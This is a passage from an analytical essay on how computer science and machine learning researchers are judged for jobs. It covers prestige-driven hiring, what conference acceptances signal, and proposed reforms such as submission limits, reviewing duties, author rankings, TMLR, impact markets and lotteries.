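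The easiest measure to obtain is the university where a researcher earned their doctorate. Computing departments seem to rely heavily on it, or on things closely related to it. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (2018) describes a hand-collected record of 5,032 professors in all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016) used hiring records of this kind to rank institutions by who hires whose graduates, and found that only 12% of professors worked at an institution ranked above the one that trained them. *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) reports a similar pattern in computer science, business and history, with 86% to 91% of hires moving down the ranking.

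The method exaggerates the hierarchy somewhat, because it picks the order of institutions that makes upward moves as rare as possible. Some hierarchy is also inevitable when a few departments train most of the professors, though according to the 2021 study, the real hierarchy is much steeper than this alone would produce.

These figures show that pedigree is correlated with getting jobs, but not that it predicts good research. Graduates of famous departments may be better researchers, since those departments choose from more applicants and may train them better. They may also get hired because they have better-known advisers and friends on hiring committees. Admissions committees look at acceptances too, as Raffel described, so a famous university on a CV may partly reflect papers the applicant had accepted at 21. A doctorate is hard to fake, but an applicant who earned one at an unknown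 university can't change that.

### What acceptances offer an unknown author

Anonymous review gives people without a famous university or adviser a way to be noticed. Suppose an employer believes 40% of graduates from a famous department are strong researchers, compared with 10% from an unknown one. Suppose also that strong researchers get a paper accepted 50% of the time and others 20% of the time. One acceptance raises the employer's estimate for the unknown graduate from 10% to 22%. A second raises it to 41% if the two decisions are independent, which is about the employer's estimate for the famous graduate before seeing any papers. A famous graduate with the same two papers would be at 81%.

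This depends on committees treating unknown authors fairly, and the evidence suggests that they roughly do when names are hidden. Ratings of the most prestigious authors' papers fell after ICLR hid authors' names from reviewers, and area chairs did not favour borderline papers from leading institutions. Faculty hiring, where committees know who the applicants are, is much more closely tied to prestige, though studies of hiring and peer review measure prestige differently.

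But anonymity protects an author only during review. A student at a little-known university may have less computing power, nobody to tell her what reviewers expect, and no time to resubmit a rejected paper before her funding ends. Even if she is a strong researcher, her chance of acceptance could be well below a half, so an employer should read less into a lack of accepted papers. The ICLR career data include people's education, so we could probably use them to test the whole argument by checking whether an acceptance helps graduates of unknown universities more than graduates of famous ones.

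Employers can combine measures, which helps most when the measures go wrong for different reasons. Citations and venues overlap because publishing in a prestigious venue brings citations. An acceptance and a letter from someone who used the candidate's software overlap less. Reading candidates' work and running work trials take a lot of time, so they usually have to wait for a shortlist. The table's entries for letters and work trials rest on the least evidence.

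| Measure | Reliability | Validity | Cost to the employer | Openness to gaming | Fairness to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | Low for a few papers, better for many | Moderate for papers, weaker for people | Very low | Moderate | Fairly good |
| Citations and h-index | Low for new papers, better after years | Varies greatly by field | Very low | High | Mixed, since famous venues attract citations |
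| Letters | Uncertain | Good on who did what, if honest | Moderate | High | Poor |
| Doctoral university | High | Unclear | Very low | Low | Very poor |
| Work trial | Uncertain for research | Moderate in ordinary jobs | High | Low | Good for those who can take part |
| Reading papers | Low with one reader | Similar to an acceptance, per paper | High | Low | Good, if names don't sway the reader |

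## What changes have been proposed or tried?

Employers reward researchers for acceptances, so changing how employers judge researchers would address the cause. Conferences and journals can only change what it takes to get a paper accepted and how much an acceptance reveals about the researcher. Reformers have tried both approaches, and a few want to replace the whole system.

### Judging people on their best work

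In 2015 a CRA committee advised against judging job applicants by their number of publications. *Incentivizing Quality and Impact*, by Friedman and Schneider, presents the committee's advice, which followed interviews with more than 75 heads of academic and industrial computing units. It recommends that hiring committees judge applicants on their top one or two publications, alongside the usual letters and statements. Tenure committees are advised to consider a candidate's three to five most important publications, which may include software, and to ask outside reviewers about their depth and impact.

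Resubmitting many middling papers helps researchers when employers count acceptances, but an employer who reads only a researcher's best paper would prefer a single outstanding one. Writing more papers would still help a little, because a person with more papers has more to choose from. If the quality of someone's papers follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about half a standard deviation better than the best of four.

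Friedman and Schneider expected side effects. Researchers might help less often with other people's projects, and committees might undervalue someone who contributes to many projects without leading any. The two also thought pressure to publish more would soon return, for example as a demand for two papers a year instead of one.

The practical objection to this advice is that somebody has to read the papers. The advice covers choosing whom to interview, when a committee has the most applicants and the least time for each. It doesn't seem to have spread far. NVIDIA was asking for eight papers in 2023, and CRA was still warning about counting papers in 2025.

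### Pledges to stop using metrics

Signatories of the 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) promise not to use journal-based metrics "as a surrogate measure of the quality of individual research articles" or in hiring, promotion and funding decisions. DORA (2019) counted 13,000 individual and 880 organisational signatories. The total later passed 20,000, according to the American Society for Cell Biology's *Evolving DORA*.

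There is little evidence that signing the declaration changes decisions. Science Editor (2019) described a study in which 23% of a representative sample of US and Canadian institutions, and 40% of the research-intensive ones, mentioned the impact factor or a similar term in their review, promotion and tenure documents. The impact factor was therefore still common six years after the declaration's release, but these figures don't separate signatories from other institutions. Few of the institutions may have signed. University Affairs' *The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment continues to gain traction* found only seven universities and colleges among 981 Canadian signatories.

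Some signatories have changed their procedures. When the council of EMBO, a European organisation of life scientists, chooses the winner of its Gold Medal, it now begins with four-minute summaries of each nominee's work and bans any discussion of where the nominee published. EMBO's *turning dora theory into practice* reports that the ban completely changed the council's discussions. This is EMBO's own account, and such a ban is easier to apply to a prize with a short list of nominees. The Wellcome Trust and the British research councils have also told their panels to judge the content of papers, but panel members can follow this instruction in discussion and still notice journal names on a CV.

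DORA's promise concerns journals, so a computing department could keep it and still count NeurIPS papers. The European Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment of 2022, which the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) promotes, is broader. Its signatories promise to rely mainly on qualitative judgment, to abandon inappropriate uses of journal and publication metrics, including the h-index, and to keep rankings of institutions out of the assessment of researchers. They also agree to produce an action plan within about a year and to revise their criteria at least once within about five. The earliest signatories have until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge the results. Signatories have plenty of freedom to decide which uses of metrics are "inappropriate". Qualitative judgment also has limits, since one expert's reading of a paper seems to be only about as informative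 as its acceptance.

Agreements among hundreds of institutions take years. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* (2026), Amit Harlev, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Cornell, urged each organisation to act on its own immediately. He wants hiring committees to use this year's job adverts to name the activities they expect to remain valuable as AI improves, and then to give those activities real weight. He deliberately left the choice of activities to each committee.

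He argues that mathematicians face a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who uses AI to publish solutions quickly, with barely adequate writing, forces everyone else to do the same or lose the credit for being first. Harlev had used AI to solve an open problem and then spent three weeks with his adviser making the proof clear, while worrying that somebody else would publish first.

But an advert this autumn only changes which of the applicants' past work counts, which disadvantages people who followed the old rules. A student who applies to 50 departments will also keep working toward whatever most of them reward. Still, a department can take this step with little effort and without anyone else's agreement.

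### Rationing submissions

Conferences have mostly responded to the large number of submissions by setting limits. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, of which only one could be a paper where no author had ever published at a major AI venue. The penalty for exceeding either limit was rejection of the excess papers, chosen at random.

The limit of 20 papers per author affects hardly anyone. ICLR's chairs thought a much lower limit would be defensible, but they worried about junior researchers, who can't control how many papers their professor joins. The one-paper limit applies to submissions that come without a reviewer, which made up about 20% of the total in 2026. The chairs rejected a quarter of these without review, and committees accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. About 40% of the papers without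 a reviewer had authors with several such papers, so the rule could have affected at most about 8% of that year's submissions. It would have blocked fewer than that, because each author could still submit one.

Arbuzov and colleagues used their model of the NeurIPS experiments to simulate this limit and two stricter ones. The figures in the table are relative to all the papers that authors wrote, including those they could not submit.

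| Limit | Papers submitted | Reviewing hours per paper written | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.0 | 91% | |
| ICLR's one-paper limit | 96% | 5.8 | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 90% | 5.4 | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 76% | 4.5 | 89% | 29% |

In the model, ICLR's rule saves about 4% of the reviewing and mostly affects newcomers, who make up 29% of authors. The model probably makes the rule look worse than it is, because its newcomers write papers as good as everyone else's, while in ICLR's data, papers without a qualified author did much worse. The simulation is more persuasive about the limit of two, which saves 24% of the reviewing hours because it makes authors choose their best work, but also keeps about 6% of the very best papers from being submitted.

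The number of papers kept growing despite the limits, though it might have grown more without them. Between the abstract and paper deadlines, ICLR warned authors who were over a limit, which could explain part of the gap between the number of submissions people reported and the number of papers in the data.

Random rejection also removes more papers than necessary. Suppose the limit is 20 papers per author, and two researchers each have 21, including one they wrote together. Rejecting the joint paper brings both within the limit, while rejecting at random will usually remove two papers. The method in *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) rejects as few papers as possible. In tests on 11 years of ICLR submissions, it avoided up to 19% of unnecessary rejections.

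The main objection to the one-paper limit is that it makes an established researcher's name valuable to newcomers, who can escape the limit by adding one qualified author who did no work. ICLR admitted this and asked people to report offers of such authorship. If this happened, an acceptance would be weaker evidence about each listed author.

### Making authors review

ICLR 2027 also required every submission with a qualified author to have at least one such author registered to write at least three reviews, and anyone on three or more papers to write at least six. A paper needs about three reviews, so a researcher with one submission would write about as many reviews as it uses. But a professor on 20 papers with 20 different first-time students would have to write only six reviews, while those papers would use about 60.

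Other conferences rely on penalties. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, warned that reviewers who neglect the job may have all their submissions rejected. The same can happen to every author of a paper that abuses the system, such as one of a batch of near-identical papers, even if some authors didn't know about the abuse. The chairs wanted group leaders to check what is submitted under their names. But an honest student can lose a good paper because of something a co-author did elsewhere.

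Requiring authors to review can add reviewers, but it doesn't give them more time. ACL Rolling Review (ARR) announced in December 2025 that it would reject papers whose authors had not registered to review. By the May 2026 cycle, it was falling behind. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*, it told authors that it could not reduce anyone's load because nobody would take over the reviews. It offered to waive the usual penalty for authors who withdrew their papers to avoid reviewing.

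### Asking the authors which paper is best

Authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations at ICML 2023, and the *Isotonic Mechanism* uses such rankings to correct review scores. If an author ranks n papers from best to worst and their average review scores are y₁ to yₙ in that order, it finds the adjusted scores r₁ to rₙ that minimise

(y₁ − r₁)² + (y₂ − r₂)² + … + (yₙ − rₙ)², with r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

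Suppose the papers an author ranks first, second and third get review scores of 5, 7 and 4. The reviewers scored her second choice above her first, so the mechanism gives both papers their average, 6, and leaves the third at 4.

Under the Isotonic Mechanism, an author has a reason to rank her papers honestly only if each extra point on a paper is worth at least as much to her as the one before. Wen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism*, found that this condition does not hold for acceptance decisions, because a paper that is already safe gains nothing from a higher score. Suppose the threshold is 6 and an author has papers with scores of 8 and 5. If she ranks them honestly, the conference accepts one. If she ranks the weaker paper first, the mechanism averages the scores to 6.5 and the conference accepts both. Wen and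 colleagues therefore recommend the mechanism for best paper awards. If each author can nominate only one paper, she has a reason to be honest as long as a higher score never hurts her.

ICML tested authors' rankings of their own submissions from 2023 to 2025 and adopted them in 2026 in a much weaker form, without adjusting any scores. According to ICML, it flagged a paper to the area chair when the reviews and the author's ranking differed greatly, and the chair could recruit another reviewer or look at the reviews again. An author could still rank a borderline paper first to get it a second look, but that would help her much less than a higher score. ICML hasn't reported whether the flags changed any decisions, and they don't help a student with only one submission.

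### Help from AI

Conferences first had to decide how reviewers may use language models. ICLR 2026 required reviewers to disclose any use and held them responsible for what they submitted. ICML allowed broader use if a paper's authors consented, and when it compared two policies, it found almost no effect on ratings or decisions. It also planned to let authors get AI comments on a draft before the deadline, which might remove some errors before review.

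AI can also comment on reviews, a modest use that leaves every judgment to people. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues gave reviewers automatic suggestions for making vague or mistaken comments more useful, and 27% of those who received them revised their reviews.

Letting a model write the reviews would save much more time, but would weaken acceptance as a measure in one respect. Three researchers make partly different mistakes, which average out, while three reviews from the same model are likely to share its mistakes. If conferences all used similar models, a paper underrated at one would be underrated at the others too. Because the reviews would agree more often, decisions would look more reliable without being more accurate.

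### Accepting more papers

A conference could also accept more papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that NeurIPS could raise its acceptance rate without making decisions much more arbitrary. At a rate of about 34%, the two 2021 committees would have agreed on a larger share of the accepted papers, but their advantage over a lottery would have been no greater.

Higher acceptance rates would also reduce work. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success and authors try up to four times, a paper is submitted 2.7 times on average. With a 35% chance, the average falls to 2.3, about 14% fewer, and the paper's chance of eventual acceptance rises from 68% to 82%. Easier acceptance might cancel this reduction by attracting more papers. Venue space is less of an obstacle than it was, because ICML now lets authors publish in the proceedings without attending or presenting.

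Sankaralingam (2025), in *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review*, objected that if a conference accepted half of its submissions, tenure committees and employers would turn to less transparent signs of prestige, such as an applicant's university or personal contacts. These would be worse for outsiders than noisy reviews. The risk is real, but raising the acceptance rate from 25% to 35% would make an acceptance only somewhat less informative and a rejection somewhat more informative.

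### Journals without deadlines

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, has changed what acceptance means more than any leading conference has. According to TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether at least some readers would be interested. A paper that meets both criteria should be accepted even if its contribution is modest. Authors can submit at any time and revise during review.

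The journal awards prestige separately, through certifications. Its editors describe a "Featured" paper as one that a top conference would probably choose for a talk or spotlight, and an "Outstanding" one as the equivalent of a best paper. Since October 2025 it has also taken part in a scheme that lets selected journal papers appear at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *2024 TMLR Annual Report*, reported that TMLR accepted 69% of the papers on which it reached a decision after review, or 51% if withdrawals and immediate rejections are counted. The median short paper took 97 days, compared with 126 at NeurIPS that year. But submissions had grown from about 100 to 150 a month while the pool of reviewers shrank slightly, and editors often complained that reviewers didn't respond. Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take*, examined 4,865 decisions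 and found a median of 45 days from the third review to the decision, although the journal's guidance implies 35. Papers that waited longer were hardly more likely to be rejected, so the delay doesn't seem to reflect harder decisions.

TMLR has had to ration submissions too. Each author has a yearly budget, and a paper with more authors uses less of each author's budget. The limits appear to run from two papers a year for someone who works alone to nine for someone whose papers each have nine authors. They double for reviewers and editors, which rewards reviewing without requiring it.

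Asking reviewers mainly about correctness, as TMLR does, removes the question they disagree about most, which is how significant a paper is. Employers want to know that too. A TMLR acceptance shows only that a person can do sound work, so employers have to rely on the journal's certifications for the rest, and these bring back the judgment of significance. Three editors choosing the best papers may be no more consistent than the NeurIPS committees were in choosing talks and spotlights. Judging correctness separately still helps authors, because a sound paper gets published even if it is unlucky in how its importance is judged.

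### A market in papers

Sankaralingam's *Impact Market*, proposed in December 2025, would separate publication from credit across a whole conference. A committee would first accept every sound paper. Senior researchers would then get a limited number of tokens to invest in the papers they expected to matter, and each paper's total would be its public score. Three years later, the conference would compare the investments with citations, use of the paper's software and other signs of impact. Investors who had chosen well would have more influence in the next round than those who had backed friends or fashionable work.

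An employer would get a graded score within months instead of a yes or no. The score would better match how unevenly papers turn out. Of the 55 papers at one computer architecture conference in 2017, the ten most cited received about three quarters of the group's citations.

In Sankaralingam's simulations, the share of high-impact papers that the system identified rose from 28% to over 85%. Most of the gain came from letting investors choose which papers to judge and how much to stake. A passive market, where they could not choose, did no better than current review when the investors had little skill. The result therefore depends on experts knowing what they are good at judging, and nobody has tested this at a conference. Sankaralingam suggested first running the market in the background of a real conference.

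He expected critics to call it a popularity contest and gave investors two separate budgets to counter this. A harder problem is that the market could make its own predictions come true. Researchers would read and cite the papers with high scores, and the citations would then confirm the investors' predictions. Acceptance already increases citations in this way, and a public ranking of every paper might strengthen the effect.

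### Reading summaries first

Arbuzov and colleagues propose keeping the single decision but using reviewers' time differently. Out of 1,000 submissions, an AI system would turn back the 200 least ready, checking form and basic soundness but not the idea. It would summarize each remaining paper under four headings (the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence), and the authors would correct the summary. One author per submission would serve as a reader. Readers would rank summaries in sets of ten, and 20 readers would see each summary. The top 300 papers would then get three full reviews each, and the conference would accept 245.

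Sorting ten summaries takes about an hour in this plan. If a full review takes three hours, each submission requires an average of 4.3 hours of work, with 1.6 hours for sorting and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 hours for reviewing. For the 40,458 papers at ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues calculated about 87 working years, compared with 188 for the reviews ICLR collected. The 87 years don't include the half hour that authors would spend correcting each summary, which would add about eight years.

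In simulations with reviews as noisy as ICLR's, the plan selected 76% of the best quarter of papers, while the present system selected 53%. These numbers depend on assuming that someone who spends six minutes on a summary judges the paper about as well as a reviewer who reads all of it. That sounds generous, but the plan still did better than the present system when the researchers made the sorting three times as noisy in their model of NeurIPS. The conference then accepted 86% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% today.

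In one encouraging precedent, astronomers who apply for time on the ALMA telescope rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Over more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings varied about as much as the scores of expert panels. This result may not carry over to machine learning papers, because proposals are written to be judged in a few pages, while a paper's weakness is often in its experiments.

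The 700 papers that go no further would get no written review, and readers could rank a competitor's summary low. Arbuzov and colleagues also worried that short summaries might favour work that is easy to explain and hard to dispute. If so, acceptances would measure researchers more consistently but reward safe projects even more.

### Raffel's three venues

Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (June 2026) presents its ideas in "decreasing order of ridiculousness". The first is a journal that would accept only handwritten papers, including handwritten plots. People could still copy out an AI's work by hand, but the tedium would restore some of the effort that made a paper a useful signal.

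The second is a journal in which AI reviews every submission within minutes, for a small fee that covers the cost. Raffel thought acceptance would show that a paper met the most basic requirements, and that the journal might draw AI-written papers away from other venues. It would draw them away only if employers gave some credit for its acceptances, and people would then have a reason to produce papers for it by the hundred.

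A third proposal is a conference without submissions. Its committee would invite people who had published something influential in the past year or so, and they could speak about newer work. The committee would judge the influence a paper has already had instead of predicting it, which should be more accurate. A year may be too short, however, since even good papers often have few citations by then. Invitations also favour people the committee already knows, and a student may need a job before anyone has noticed her work.

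### Drawing lots

Some research funders openly use lotteries. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots among proposals near the funding line when its panels can't choose between them, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants by lottery since 2013. A conference could accept the clearly good papers, reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots among the rest.

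In the simulation of ICLR 2027, 17% of papers had an average rating above the cutoff and 21% had exactly the cutoff rating. A conference that wanted to accept 32% could accept every paper above the cutoff and draw lots to accept about 71% of those at the cutoff. The lottery would save area chairs the time they spend on close calls, and employers would know that many acceptances were partly luck. It would also give studies of citations and careers the randomized comparison they lack, because authors who won the draw would differ from those who lost only by chance.

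The case against choosing papers by lottery is that choosing them by their reviews probably works better than chance, even if not by much. A lottery also does nothing to discourage volume, since anyone who can write four middling papers gets four chances. In Smaldino and colleagues' model of research funding, a lottery improved methods only because applicants first had to meet a standard of rigour, so the screening matters more than the lottery.

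### Abolishing review before publication

The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argued in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) that science should give up peer review before publication. Researchers would post their papers when they thought them ready, and others would comment on, correct and cite them. Journals could still choose the best work from the papers already posted.

They pointed out that review takes up a great deal of researchers' time and delays results. They found no good evidence that it sorts strong papers from weak ones better than readers would after publication, or that it prevents much misconduct. They therefore concluded that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to keep it.

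One proposal is to publish papers without reviewing them first. Machine learning already does this in part, since many authors post preprints before review. This weakens the objection that review delays publication, and leaves reviewers' time as most of the remaining burden. The case for the proposal also depends on review sorting papers badly, but the evidence for that is mixed, since reviewers' ratings do predict citations, though weakly.

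Heesen and Bright took two objections seriously. People outside a field use publication as a sign that experts have checked a claim, and without that sign they might trust the wrong papers. Readers might also turn to famous authors even more than they do now, so early success would bring more attention. Darrell Rowbottom defended the existing practice in a reply, *Peer Review May Not Be Such a Bad Idea* (2022).

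The second objection matters most for judging researchers. An anonymous committee has to read papers by people it has never heard of, but nobody has to read their preprints. Sankaralingam argued that posting papers without review makes credit depend on an author's existing reputation, university and skill at promotion on social media. Without a committee, a graduate of an unknown department would need some other way to get their work read.
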